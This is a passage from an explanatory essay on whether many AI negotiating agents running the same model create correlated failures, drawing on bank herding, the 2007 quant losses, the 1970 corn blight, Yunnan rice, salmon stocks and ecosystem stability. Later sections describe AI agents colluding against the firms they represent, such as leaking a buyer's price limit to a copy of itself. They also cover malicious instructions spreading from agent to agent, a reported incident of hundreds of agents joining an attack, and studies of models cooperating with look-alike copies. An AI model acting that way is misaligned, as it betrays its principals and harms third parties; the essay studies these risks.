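The models often avoided the obvious answer in the same way when they were rewarded for differing. They chose Q 33% of the time when asked for a letter of the alphabet, and many chose Kyoto or Ulaanbaatar instead of Paris. Results varied widely between models. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 85% of the time when rewarded for matching and 12% when rewarded for differing, while copies of the small Gemma 3 model agreed more than 90% of the time in both cases.

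Part of the problem is that models are poor at choosing randomly. Ballestero and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten of the models at the lowest and highest available temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). At the lowest temperature, copies agreed significantly more often in all three versions of the experiment, which helped them when they had to match but hurt them when they had to differ. The highest temperature lowered agreement, but not by a statistically significant amount. At both settings, the models were still better than people at matching and worse at differing.

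More detailed instructions helped more. When the researchers asked the models to list 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies of the same model picked the same answer only 12% of the time, and different models 4%. So the models could have differed more often than they did with simpler instructions. Asking each model to answer for a person of a given age, occupation and background brought the results closer to people's, but a gap remained. These personas made it harder for different models to match each other's answers, but no easier for them to differ.

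This is close to a direct measurement of the trade-off between shared conventions and diversity. H is the chance that two randomly paired agents run the same model, so the table also gives the average result for a whole market. With one model, pairs match successfully 72% of the time and differ successfully 73% of the time. With five equal models, H is 0.2, and success falls by about 15 percentage points on matching, to 57%, and rises by about 14 on differing, to 87%. If success is worth the same in both tasks, the mixed market does better when more than about 51% of encounters reward differing.

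Naming a city still differs from bargaining because every matching answer has the same payoff, so the partners never want different agreements, and they can't exchange messages. In a negotiation, identical behavior can also be good or bad. Two agents that each claim $50 of the $100 have a deal, but two that each claim $60 do not. The experiment also measures how well agents avoid each other on purpose, whereas correlated failures are accidental.

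Ballestero and colleagues also cite a bargaining study in which Imas, Lee and Misra found no sign that interactions became more uniform when AI agents took part. The similarity of the models' answers may therefore matter less once the models can respond to an opponent. It may also shrink as models improve, since the models that reasoned step by step were better at making their answers differ than those that did not.

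### The case for a shared model

Some scholars doubt that monoculture is bad in general. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend even the extreme case in which one algorithm makes every hiring decision. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 model of hiring.)

Hedden and Raghavan respond to the common complaint that a shared algorithm shuts the same people out everywhere. They argue that when the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people left without one. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten get no job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Separate algorithms can also exclude strong candidates. Someone whom all 90 rank second could still get no job if every firm has a different favorite.

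This reply is much weaker for bargaining, because the number of deals isn't fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, a candidate would have a better chance with several algorithms than with one. They set this case aside because a mixed market would then have more jobs. But a negotiating agent often works this way, accepting any offer that beats its disagreement point. If it wrongly rejects an offer, the deal may not happen.

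Suppose a small supplier approaches five buyers whose agents each have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting its offer. The supplier loses half a deal on average, whether or not the agents use the same model. But if they all do, the supplier has a 10% chance of losing all five deals, compared with one in 100,000 if the agents err independently.

Sharing a model can also make faults easier to fix. Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when a single algorithm produces all the results. Likewise, the developer of the seller's agent that always proposes the midpoint could correct this behavior everywhere with one update. In a market with many models, each developer would have to find and fix the faults in its own model.

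Their strongest argument is that a shared system can contain diversity. In their simulations, firms chose among 1,000 candidates using noisy estimates of quality. Firms with separate estimates made better hires than firms that shared a single estimate. But firms that shared the average of all the separate estimates did best, because every decision drew on all the information. Such a combination of models is called an ensemble.

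An ensemble could be just as useful for reading contracts. If five models each misread 1% of clauses independently, a majority would misread about one clause in 100,000. An ensemble failure would affect every firm, but failures would be so rare that both the average loss and the variance would be far lower than if each firm used one of the five models.

The benefit depends on the models making independent errors. If half of each model's errors came from a cause that affected all five, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.5, the majority would still be wrong about once in 200 cases. Ballestero and colleagues cite evidence that language models' errors are highly correlated. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that ensembles may not be practical, and in bargaining, firms would have to pay for several models to work on every decision. An ensemble also needs different models to combine, so the case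 for ensembles is an argument against assigning each firm its own model, but not against keeping several models in existence.

Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about learning perhaps the most compelling. Suppose buyers always choose the supplier with the best record. If a good supplier has bad luck with its first few orders and all buyers share the same records, nobody may ever try it again. If several groups of buyers keep separate records, each group gives the supplier another chance. In their simulation of 1,000 successive choices between two options, having more separate groups led to fewer failures to identify the better option. They reply that many platforms deliberately try uncertain options, and that even a little variety in what users want can produce enough experimentation.

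They also argue that competition limits the harm, since a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. This works when being different brings a firm a private gain, but not for the risk that the variance formula describes. A firm that chooses a model with a 1% failure rate faces that rate whether it is the model's only user or one of thousands. If its customers and suppliers bear most of the extra damage when everyone fails at once, the firm has little reason to pay for a different model.

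## Herding and common risk models in finance

Banks face a similar problem when they choose what to own, and they are also tempted to copy each other, because copying can make a bank safer while making the whole system more fragile.

### Two banks and two kinds of loan

Suppose two banks each have $100 to lend, either to farms or to property developers. In any year, each kind of loan has a 90% chance of losing nothing, an 8% chance of losing 40% of its value and a 2% chance of losing 80%. Losses on the two kinds of loan are independent. A bank fails if it loses more than $25.

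If one bank lends only to farms and the other only to developers, each fails in 10% of years. A bank that splits its money equally between the two can survive a 40% loss on one kind of loan, because that costs it only $20. It still fails in the 4.6% of years when either kind loses 80% or both lose 40%.

| | A given bank fails | Exactly one bank fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank makes one kind of loan | 10% | 18% | 1% |
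| Both banks split equally | 4.6% | 0% | 4.6% |

Each bank more than halves its own risk by splitting, whatever the other bank does. But once both have split, they own the same loans and can only fail together. If two failures in the same year do more than five times the damage of one, the public would be better off with the specialized banks. That could easily be true, since the customers of one failed bank can move to the other, but not if both fail.

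Haldane and May (2011) argue in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* that banks had diversified in much the same way before the 2008 financial crisis, so their balance sheets grew more alike and the system as a whole became less diverse. *Inefficient Diversification* reaches a similar conclusion from a formal model in which a bank's depositors bear part of the cost of joint failures.

Managers' self-interest also leads banks to copy each other. VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* points out that managers who do badly along with their peers keep their jobs. A purchasing manager choosing a negotiating agent is in a similar position, since the most popular model is the easiest choice to defend afterwards.

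### When everyone has the same limit

Banks can also endanger each other by following the same rule about when to sell. Persaud (2000) warned about this in *Sending the Herd off the Cliff Edge*, when regulators were encouraging banks to adopt risk management that responds to market prices.

Persaud's example is a limit on daily earnings at risk, which is how much a bank could lose over the next day with, say, a 1% probability. The bank estimates this from how much prices have moved in the past and how closely they have moved together.

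For example, a bank might hold $100 million in shares whose price typically moves by 1% a day. If price changes follow a bell curve, the bank has a 1% chance of losing more than about $2.3 million in a day, which is within its limit of $2.5 million. If the typical daily move rises to 1.5%, the $2.3 million rises to about $3.5 million, and the bank has to sell about $28 million of shares to get back under its limit.

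Selling when estimated risk exceeds a daily limit is sensible for one bank, but if ten banks have the same limit and similar shares, they all try to sell on the same day. Their sales push prices down and make them more volatile, so the risk estimates rise again and the banks have to sell more. A bank with no daily limit could wait, or even buy. In *Liquidity Black Holes* (2002), Persaud argues that the approach had spread from banks to other financial institutions, which would leave fewer potential buyers.

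He thought the approach would probably help in the long run, once markets had become better at telling good investments from unsustainable ones. His objection largely holds even if banks use different models to pick investments, because they would still sell together if they owned similar shares and had the same limit. A negotiation protocol could have the same effect if it required every agent to suspend talks whenever a price index moved by more than 5%.

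### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds in the United States suffered record losses. According to press reports, they lost between 5% and 30% that month. The funds used computer models to choose hundreds of shares to buy and hundreds to bet against, in roughly equal amounts, so that movements in the overall market would cancel out. The overall market was calm when the losses began, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose on both August 7 and August 8.

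Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' holdings, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better. The strategy lost 1.16% on August 7, 2.83% on August 8 and 2.86% on August 9. Together these losses were 7.6 times a typical three-day movement, based on 2006 data. On August 10 the strategy gained 5.92%, and it ended the week down only 0.43%.

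A permanent flaw in the strategy would not explain such a quick recovery. Khandani and Lo propose instead that one or more large portfolios had to sell in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. The sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned. The seller also had to buy back shares that it and similar funds had bet against, which raised their prices. Similar funds lost money on both groups of shares and began to cut their own positions, which spread the losses further.

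Borrowing makes this kind of spiral much worse. Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own money and $80 million in positions. If the positions lose 4%, the fund has $6.8 million of its own money and $76.8 million in positions. To get back to a ratio of eight to one, it must close positions worth $22.4 million, more than a quarter of the total. A fund that had borrowed nothing could have waited for prices to recover.

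The funds had borrowed heavily partly because there were so many of them. As competition grew and markets changed, the simulated strategy's average daily return before trading costs fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, so funds needed more leverage to keep delivering the returns investors expected. In August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was heading for collapse, the same simulated strategy had shown no sign of stress.

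In a follow-up, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades to date the sales more precisely. They found signs of a short burst on August 1, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on August 6, from the market's opening until about 1 p.m. They also suspect that some hedge funds that had been acting as market makers (traders who stand ready to buy when others sell and to sell when others buy) pulled back from August 8, which would have left fewer buyers during the sell-off.

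A portfolio that followed one common strategy with eight-to-one leverage would have lost about 31% of its value over August 8 and 9. Yet by the close of trading on August 13, all five strategies Khandani and Lo tracked were within 2% of their values on the morning of August 8. Funds that kept their positions recovered most of their losses, while funds that cut their positions, as a prudent risk manager might advise, missed part of the rebound.

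The evidence for this account is indirect, and Khandani and Lo repeatedly urge readers to be skeptical of it. If they are right, the episode was a different kind of correlated failure from every copy of a model misreading the same clause. Different firms had built their own models, and they could lose money together without any single algorithm breaking down. A concentration index that counted models could have been low throughout. The losses depended on how much the funds' holdings overlapped, which the funds apparently didn't know.

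### A shared contract for derivatives

Finance also has decades of experience with common rules, much of it good. Its closest equivalent to a shared bargaining template is the master agreement of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body. Firms use it for derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. ISDA published the first version in 1987 and major revisions in 1992 and 2002.

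Two firms that expect to trade sign the ISDA agreement once. Its printed terms cover how they make payments, what counts as a default and what happens after one. These terms apply unless the firms change them in a separate schedule, which also records their choices. Each later trade then needs only a short confirmation with the price, the amount and the dates. Because the printed terms don't set the price, the agreement's success is evidence for common procedures but little evidence for or against common rules for splitting gains.

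One of its most valuable terms is netting. Suppose a bank owes a manufacturer $30 million on one contract, the manufacturer owes the bank $50 million on another, and the bank fails. Without netting, the manufacturer might have to pay the full $50 million and wait with the other creditors for a fraction of its $30 million. With netting, it pays the $20 million difference, which settles both contracts.

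Firms need careful procedures as well as a common contract. By 2005, dealers in credit derivatives, which pay out when a borrower defaults, had built up a large backlog of trades that nobody had confirmed in writing. Many firms handled the paperwork by hand. Some transferred trades to new owners without asking the other side, so a dealer might not know who owed it money. Under pressure from regulators, the large dealers adopted electronic confirmation and a common procedure for transfers, and they cleared most of the backlog within about a year. These changes did not require any firm to revise its view of a fair price.

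Common settlement rules fixed a different problem, the risk that one side of a trade pays and the other doesn't. In 1974, German regulators closed the Herstatt bank after it had received German marks but before it had paid the dollars it owed in return. Since 2002, a shared institution called CLS has settled many currency trades by releasing each side's payment only if the other side has paid too. Two AI agents could use the same rule for an exchange, so that neither has to deliver first and trust the other to follow.

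### The price of sharing a contract or a clearing house

A mistake in a common contract affects everyone who has signed it. One clause of the ISDA agreement lets a firm withhold payments while the other side is in default, but it didn't specify for how long. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, some firms that owed it money used the clause to stop paying. A bankruptcy judge in New York ruled in 2009 that a firm could not do so indefinitely, while the Court of Appeal in London decided in 2012 that the payments could stay suspended as long as the default lasted. The clause therefore had different meanings in the market's two main centers. In 2014, ISDA published an amendment that lets the parties set a time limit. The shared text had spread the ambiguity, but it also let one amendment serve the whole market.

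Central clearing gives traders a shared counterparty as well as a shared contract text. A clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. If A owes B $10 million, B owes C the same amount and C owes A the same amount, the clearing house can cancel all three debts. In a lecture on banking and ecology, May credits clearing houses with making the market more transparent and reducing fire sales, but says they leave some problems unresolved.

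One such problem is that the clearing house itself can suffer losses. In September 2018, a single Norwegian trader in electricity contracts defaulted at Nasdaq's clearing house in Stockholm. The losses exceeded his collateral and used up about two-thirds of a fund to which all the members had contributed, so firms that had never traded with him helped cover them.

Clearing houses also demand more collateral when prices become more volatile. This protects them as Persaud's daily limit protects a bank, with the same side effect, because every member has to find cash at the same time. An arbiter that settled every negotiation between AI agents would need similar attention. It could go bankrupt only if it guaranteed payment as well as calculating the price.

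### Language models as traders

Trading by language models could change how often traders herd. Herding in the strict sense means ignoring your own information to follow other people's trades. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee, two US Federal Reserve economists, had language models play a trading game that earlier researchers had used with people. Each trader receives a private hint about what an asset is worth, sees the earlier trades and then decides what to do. The price already reflects the earlier trades, so in the basic game a trader should rely on its own hint.

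The models did this more often than people had. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles caused by following the crowd. But they also got the models to herd by explicitly telling them to maximize profit when following others was the profitable choice.

These results are reassuring about imitation, but less so about the risk that similar models will make similar trades. The game gives traders different hints, whereas thousands of copies of a model in a real market would often read the same news. If they all drew the same conclusion from it, they would trade in the same direction even if they ignored each other. Ballestero and colleagues found that copies of a model often give the same answer even when they have no reason to match. A market run by such models might have less imitation than a human one and still have more trades in the same direction.

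The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, published *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* in 2024. It lists market correlations and dependence on a few outside providers among the main vulnerabilities. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI-based trading could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks.

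Both bodies were warning about what could happen, and neither claimed that a shared language model had already caused a crisis. But regulators who supervise one firm at a time could easily miss the danger. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* describes rules under which investment firms must limit the size of orders, test their algorithms and be able to halt trading in an emergency. A hundred firms could each follow these rules and still all hold the same shares, as the quantitative funds did.

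### When negotiators are like traders

The physicist Neil Johnson objected to basing financial policy on simple models borrowed from other fields. Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets* quotes him asking whether anyone would fly in a paper plane scaled up to the size of a 747. The same caution applies to using lessons from finance for AI negotiators, because traders are connected in ways that many negotiators are not.

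A fund that sells shares lowers their price for every other owner, and owners who have borrowed money may then have to sell too. In Anthropic's staff market, by contrast, a bad price for a snowboard had no obvious effect on the price of ping-pong balls. If the agents trading there had all made the same mistake, the total loss would have been roughly the sum of the individual losses.

The difference depends on k, the average number of other deal failures that each failure directly causes. Each of those causes k more in turn, so one initial failure leads to 1 + k + k² + … failures in total, which equals 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1. The total is 1 when k = 0, 2 when k = 0.5, and 10 when k = 0.9.

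In a supply chain, k is likely to be above zero. If a pump maker can't agree with its steel supplier, it may have no pumps to deliver, and its customer may have to delay a building. Failures can also spread through cash, because a supplier that relies on this month's payments to buy next month's materials can't wait out a delay, much like a fund with a lot of debt. Mixing the models reduces how many deals fail at once on a bad day, but it does little to reduce k. Spare stock, longer deadlines and cash reserves reduce k, just as lower leverage would have helped the funds in 2007.

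A common input can also connect negotiators, even if their deals don't otherwise depend on each other. If every agent takes its cost estimates from one data provider, an error in those estimates can spoil every negotiation, no matter how varied the models are.

The problem is worse when the input also depends on the deals themselves. Consider a market full of pairs like A and B, who split $100 under the Nash default. In the first week no one has another offer, so each side gets $50, which is worth 25 units to B. An index then shows that a typical B gets 25 units, and in the second week every B's agent cites this figure as its disagreement point. The Nash rule now gives A only $25. The index rises to 37.5 units, and in the third week A gets $12.50. A's share keeps halving every week, although no model has malfunctioned and no one's real alternatives have changed.

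Like share prices for the quantitative funds, the index turns the result of one round into a reason to push further in the next. The flaw here is that an average of past deals is not an offer B could accept. If the arbiter counted only signed offers that were still open, the disagreement point would stay at zero and A would continue to get $50.

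## Crop disease, fish stocks and the value of mixed populations

People who worry about identical AI models took the word monoculture from farming, where it means growing a single crop or variety over a large area. Mixing crops can slow a disease, because many neighbors of an infected plant can't catch it. A mix of crops or fish stocks can also steady the total harvest, because its members have their bad years at different times.

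### The corn blight of 1970

Hybrid corn seed comes from crossing two inbred lines. The plants that bear the seed must not pollinate themselves, so workers used to remove their tassels, the male flowers, by hand. To avoid this labor cost, seed companies began in the early 1960s to use a trait called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which stops a plant from producing working pollen. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and corn inherits this trait only from the mother plant. Bauer, in *The Corn Blight Problem*, estimates that 85–90% of the corn grown in the United States in 1970 had the trait.

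The trait also made corn highly susceptible to a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. The strain spread from Florida and its neighbors in late winter to Minnesota and Ontario by late August. Farmers harvested 71.7 bushels an acre, about 14% less than the 83.1 forecast in July, and some fields lost nearly the whole crop.

It is hard to say how much of this the blight caused, because Bauer's figures also include losses from severe drought in some areas. *Blight is right* (2012), a blog post, argues that the weather in 1970 was fine, but concedes that yields fell further in other bad years, such as 1988 (drought) and 1993 (floods).

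The corn crop had looked diverse, but according to AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*, the plant scientist Art Hooker warned in the spring of 1970 that the hybrids shared the same cytoplasm, even though seed companies used many inbred lines. If farmers had planted 100 hybrids in equal amounts, a concentration index would have been 0.01 when calculated by hybrid, but about 0.75 to 0.82 when calculated by type of cytoplasm. The index H likewise understates concentration when it counts AI products that share a base model as different.

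A shared weakness doesn't cause a disaster every year. Bauer explains that an epidemic needs a susceptible crop, a virulent fungus and weather that favors the fungus, all at the same time. In 1971 the fungus had survived the winter and many farmers still planted susceptible seed, yet the national yield was the highest on record. More resistant seed helped, but Bauer mainly credits cool, dry weather in July and August.

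### Mixed rice in Yunnan

Zhu and colleagues (2000), in *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice*, tested mixing rice varieties on an unusually large scale in China's Yunnan province. Farmers planted mixtures in every rice field in five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999. The mixtures combined varieties susceptible to rice blast, a fungal disease, with resistant ones. Susceptible varieties had 94% less severe blast in the mixtures than when grown alone in control plots, and they yielded 89% more.

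These figures are for the susceptible varieties, so the gain for the whole harvest was smaller. But they show that in Yunnan mixing made the susceptible plants healthier, presumably because many spores landed on plants they couldn't infect. Averaging the yields of two varieties would steady the combined harvest even if the susceptible plants stayed just as sick.

Suppose one infected plant would infect four others if all its neighbors were susceptible. Those four would infect 16, and the 16 would infect 64. If only a fifth of the neighbors are susceptible, each infected plant infects 0.8 others on average. By the same formula as for chains of failed deals, the outbreak then dies out after about five plants in total. Outbreaks die out when fewer than a quarter of the neighbors are susceptible, so a modest change in the mix near that level can prevent an epidemic.

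The scale of the experiment matters because spores travel between fields. A small mixed plot surrounded by monoculture would keep receiving them from outside. In Yunnan, the farms around the control plots were mixed, so fewer spores probably reached those plots. The comparison may therefore understate how much mixing reduces disease.

Some of the extra yield may have had another cause. According to a summary by ECHO, an agricultural development organization, the susceptible varieties were taller and may have caught more light in the mixtures. ECHO also reports that farmers had stopped using fungicides by the end of the experiment, but that not every combination of varieties the researchers tried controlled the disease, so the varieties have to differ in the right way.

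### Hundreds of salmon populations

Averaging explains more of what happens in Bristol Bay, Alaska, where sockeye salmon return from the ocean to spawn in rivers and lakes. *Population diversity and the portfolio effect in an exploited species* (Schindler, Hilborn and colleagues, 2010) analyzed more than 50 years of data on several hundred populations there. Each population is adapted to its own stretch of water, and sockeye in streams less than a mile apart can differ genetically, according to Science News' *Diversified portfolio yields benefit for salmon stocks*. Some populations thrive in the same year that others do badly.

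Schindler and colleagues found that the total salmon return to Bristol Bay varied about half as much from year to year as it would have with one uniform population. They also calculated that managers would have to close the fishery about ten times as often if there were only a single population. The tenfold figure comes from a model, because nobody has observed the bay in that state.

Halving the variability is a modest result for hundreds of populations. If 400 populations were equal in size and their good and bad years were unrelated, the variability would fall to a twentieth, and four would be enough to halve it. The salmon populations must therefore often do well or badly together, which is unsurprising, since they all spend part of their lives in the same ocean. In the variance formula for AI models, a correlation of about 0.25 would give the same reduction.

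Populations can also become more alike without any of them disappearing, so counting them would not reveal the change. *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon* (Moore, McClure and colleagues, 2010) compared Bristol Bay with the Snake River basin in the northwestern United States, where people have altered the habitat much more. Over 40 years, more than 90% of the Chinook salmon populations in the Snake River basin became more synchronized with one another, while the Bristol Bay sockeye showed no such trend. Fish hatcheries expanded in the Snake River basin over the same period, but the timing alone doesn't prove that they caused the synchronization.

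### The insurance hypothesis

*Biodiversity and ecosystem productivity in a fluctuating environment* (Yachi and Loreau, 1999) sets out a general version of this idea, which ecologists call the insurance hypothesis. An ecosystem with more species is more likely to contain some that keep functioning when conditions harm the others.

A simple example shows the two effects in their mathematical model. Suppose one grass yields 10 tons in a wet year and 2 in a dry year, and another does the reverse. If wet and dry years are equally common, a field of either grass yields 6 tons on average, but its yield swings between 2 and 10. A field split evenly between them yields 6 tons every year. This is the buffering effect. If the better-suited grass could take over the whole field each year, the yield would always be 10 tons. This is the performance-enhancing effect, which raises the average yield as well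 as reducing the swings.

Both effects depend on the two grasses responding differently to the weather. If both did best in wet years, mixing them would produce neither effect. *The illusion of functional stability*, a study of microbes in water, similarly distinguishes redundancy, where several species can do the same job, from insurance, which also requires them to respond differently to change.

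The evidence that mixed populations steady output is better than the evidence that they raise the average. *General stabilizing effects of plant diversity on grassland productivity* reports that pairs of species whose growth rose and fell at different times produced a steadier total. Mixtures also tended to grow more than their species did alone, but the experiments showed no sign that the best performers raised the average by taking over.

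For AI agents, buffering would require only that the models make different mistakes. The performance-enhancing effect would also require firms to switch to whichever model was performing best under current conditions. Firms would have to identify that model in time, and if they all switched to it, they would create a monoculture.

### When more species make a system less stable

A well-known mathematical result seems to point the other way. Ecologists had long assumed that complex ecosystems are more stable than simple ones. In 1972 Robert May, who later worked on the ecology of banking, showed that this need not be true. Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, summarizes May's condition. A large system with random interactions settles down after a small disturbance only if

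d > σ√(nC).

Here n is the number of species, C is the share of possible pairs that interact, σ is the typical strength of an interaction, and d is how strongly each species returns to its normal level on its own.

With d = 1, σ = 0.3 and C = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.95 for 100 species. This is less than d, so the system is stable. With 200 species it rises to 1.34, and the system is almost certainly unstable. Each additional species gives a disturbance more routes to spread and return.

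Real ecosystems aren't random, however. When a predator eats prey, one gains and the other loses, and these opposite effects dampen disturbances. Thorne reports that Allesina and Tang accounted for this in 2012 by multiplying the right-hand side by 1 + r, where r is the negative correlation between the two effects in each pair. If r is −0.5, the 1.34 falls to 0.67 and the system of 200 species is stable again. Thorne's own analysis allows species to differ in how strongly they regulate themselves. In its simplest version, interactions can destabilize the system only if the imbalance between gains and losses outweighs the self-regulation of the species that regulates itself least.

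The arrangement of the links also affects stability. May gave an example in which a system of 12 species connected at random was almost never stable. When the 12 species formed three separate groups of four, with about the same number of links overall, the system was stable 35% of the time.

None of this is a direct argument against mixing AI models. In a market, the closest equivalent of n is the number of agents whose decisions affect each other. If 100 of 200 agents switch from one model to another, there are still 200 agents with the same trading partners. May's result is more of a warning about common protocols, which raise C by making it easier for every agent to deal with every other. Separate markets with few links between them would limit that risk but would prevent some profitable trades.

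### Why farmers plant uniform crops anyway

Uniform crops are often cheaper. Texas cytoplasm spread because it saved labor, and it was costly to give up after the blight. According to North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects*, producers of the replacement seed had to remove tassels by hand again, and the resulting hybrids performed less well.

Mixtures can also be awkward to harvest. The Yunnan farmers cut their rice by hand, so they could separate the varieties easily, but a combine harvester would have mixed the grain. According to PANNA, a group that campaigns against pesticides, some farmers in the US Pacific Northwest avoid this problem by mixing wheat varieties that differ enough to slow disease but are similar enough to harvest and sell together.

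If epidemics are rare, preventing them may not justify a smaller harvest every year. Suppose mixing reduced the harvest by 2% every year, while an epidemic reduced the harvest of uniform crops by 15%. Even if mixing prevented epidemics entirely, it would raise the average harvest only if they came more often than once every seven or eight years. People might still want the mixture to avoid a single very bad year.

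The 1970 blight also lasted only one year, according to *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, which puts the loss at about 16%. It presents the epidemic as an unlucky result of a useful technology and disputes the usual account, which blames a blunder by seed companies. The plant pathologist Pataky notes that within two years the average yield was 10% above any earlier level.

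That defense is reasonable for corn, but the crop recovered quickly partly because resistant seed still existed. The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) recounts how the blight alarmed scientists enough to produce a 1972 report on the genetic vulnerability of major crops. A single farmer has little reason to pay for keeping old varieties alive, even though every farmer may need them after an epidemic.

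### From fields to negotiating agents

Mixing different models can slow the spread of a harmful input among AI agents only if an input that misleads one model usually fails against the others. Researchers have often found that text designed to mislead one language model also misleads others, though less reliably.

Even a small chance that an instruction that misleads one model also works on others can cancel the benefit of mixing models. Suppose a malicious instruction makes each misled agent pass it on to four others, and the market has five equally common models. If the instruction works on only one model, each misled agent misleads 0.8 others on average, and the outbreak dies out as it did in the rice example. If it has a 50% chance of working on each other model, each misled agent misleads 2.4 others on average (4 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5)), and the instruction spreads. The outbreak dies out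 only if that chance is below about 6%.

Many attacks wouldn't spread from agent to agent. A dishonest supplier can send the same misleading offer directly to every buyer, whereas a rice fungus has to travel from plant to plant. Mixing the models would then reduce the number of vulnerable buyers but wouldn't protect the rest, unlike in Yunnan, where the most striking result was the better health of the susceptible plants. The supplier could also write a different message for each model, while a fungus needs a useful mutation to adapt.

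Averaging carries over to AI models more easily because it doesn't need an obstacle to transmission, but the models' errors must differ. Bristol Bay's salmon populations diverged as they adapted to separate streams over many generations. Language models learn from much of the same public text and seem to share many of their errors, so they may be more like the salmon populations of the Snake River, which have become increasingly synchronized.

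The comparison also leaves out the risk of impasse. A resistant rice plant protects its neighbor, and two salmon populations can adapt to different streams, without having to agree on anything. In the $100 example, however, A and B gain nothing unless their agents settle on the same split. Studies of crops and fish can suggest how much a mixed population might reduce shared losses, but they provide almost no evidence about how many extra impasses the mixture would cause.

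## Whether model diversity prevents collusion

Identical agents may also cooperate more easily at other people's expense. Economists and computer scientists have tested this with pricing software and language models.

Collusion between negotiating agents can take two forms. Rival suppliers' agents can all keep prices high, which benefits the suppliers at the buyers' expense. A buyer's agent and a supplier's agent can also work together against one or both of the firms they represent. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $70 for a pump and the supplier would accept $40. If the buyer's agent reveals the $70 limit to a copy of itself on the other side, the supplier can ask for $69. Two agents whose developers reward them for closing deals might agree to skip a slow inspection, which could hurt both firms.

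METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face in July. The incident does not show whether agents from several developers would have done the same.

### Why similar agents might collude more easily

Suppose two pump suppliers each quote either a high or a low price every week. Each earns $2,000 if both quote high and $1,000 if both quote low. If only one quotes low, it earns $3,000 and the other earns nothing. In any single week, a supplier earns more by quoting low whatever its rival does, so prices stay high only if both suppliers resist undercutting each other.

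Colluding sellers also need to have the same high price in mind, and copies of the same model can do this without communicating. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had language models set prices in a simulated market. In all 220 cases for each model, sellers running on Claude Haiku 4.5 opened at exactly $2.50 and sellers running on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened at exactly $3.00.

The threat of punishment can then keep the price high. Suppose a supplier values next week's profit at a fraction δ of this week's, and expects its rival to respond to any price cut by charging low prices forever. A cut gains the supplier $1,000 now and costs it $1,000 in every later week. Those later losses are worth $1,000 × δ/(1 − δ) today, which is more than the gain if δ is above 1/2.

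This assumes that the rival notices the cut. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the case where the rival may miss it. With the pump suppliers' profits, the paper's formula implies that δ must be at least 1/(1 + ρ) for collusion to last, where ρ is the chance that the rival detects a cut. If that chance is only 25%, δ must be at least 0.8. Similarity could help sustain collusion in this case because a supplier can predict how a copy of its own agent will respond.

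Copies might even keep prices high if they met only once. If a supplier is certain that its rival's agent will choose as its own does, the only possible results are $2,000 each and $1,000 each, so the high price is better. The high price can also be better without certainty. Suppose both agents plan to quote high, and that if one decides to cut, there is a probability b that the other makes the same decision. Cutting then earns 1,000b + 3,000(1 − b) dollars on average, which is less than the $2,000 from quoting high if b is above 1/2.

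An agent that follows evidential decision theory treats its own choice as evidence about what the other agent will do. Critics reply that one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, so each should still cut its price.

### What models do when told they are similar

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models act on this reasoning. Nine models played a single-round prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the pump suppliers' choice. The prompt included a score from 0% to 100% for the other player's similarity to the model, and each model chose ten times at each score.

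When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected (took the selfish option) essentially every time. As the similarity score rose, six of the nine models went from never cooperating to always cooperating, at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of cases at a score of 80%, but its rate fell back to zero at higher scores.

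In their written reasoning, the models mostly defended cooperation as the best choice for their own payoff and rarely mentioned the common good. This is worrying because models that don't care about their rivals could still collude with them. Kundu and colleagues also cite an evaluation by Anthropic in which more capable models favored evidential decision theory more, so this kind of cooperation may become more common.

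Some models cooperated even when the score was meaningless. In a further test, five of the models were told that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly treated it as noise. When the random score was 100%, one of these two still cooperated about 25% of the time and the other about 67%. Three of the original nine models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

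The researchers then calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to existing tests and had the models play each other. When the scores came from questions about moral choices, the pairs achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperating. When the scores came from a very hard exam on which the models gave different answers, they achieved less than 2%. But when each model read another's answers and reasoning on that exam and judged for itself how similar they were, the figure rose to about 62%. Putting different models in a market therefore doesn't guarantee that they will treat each other as different.

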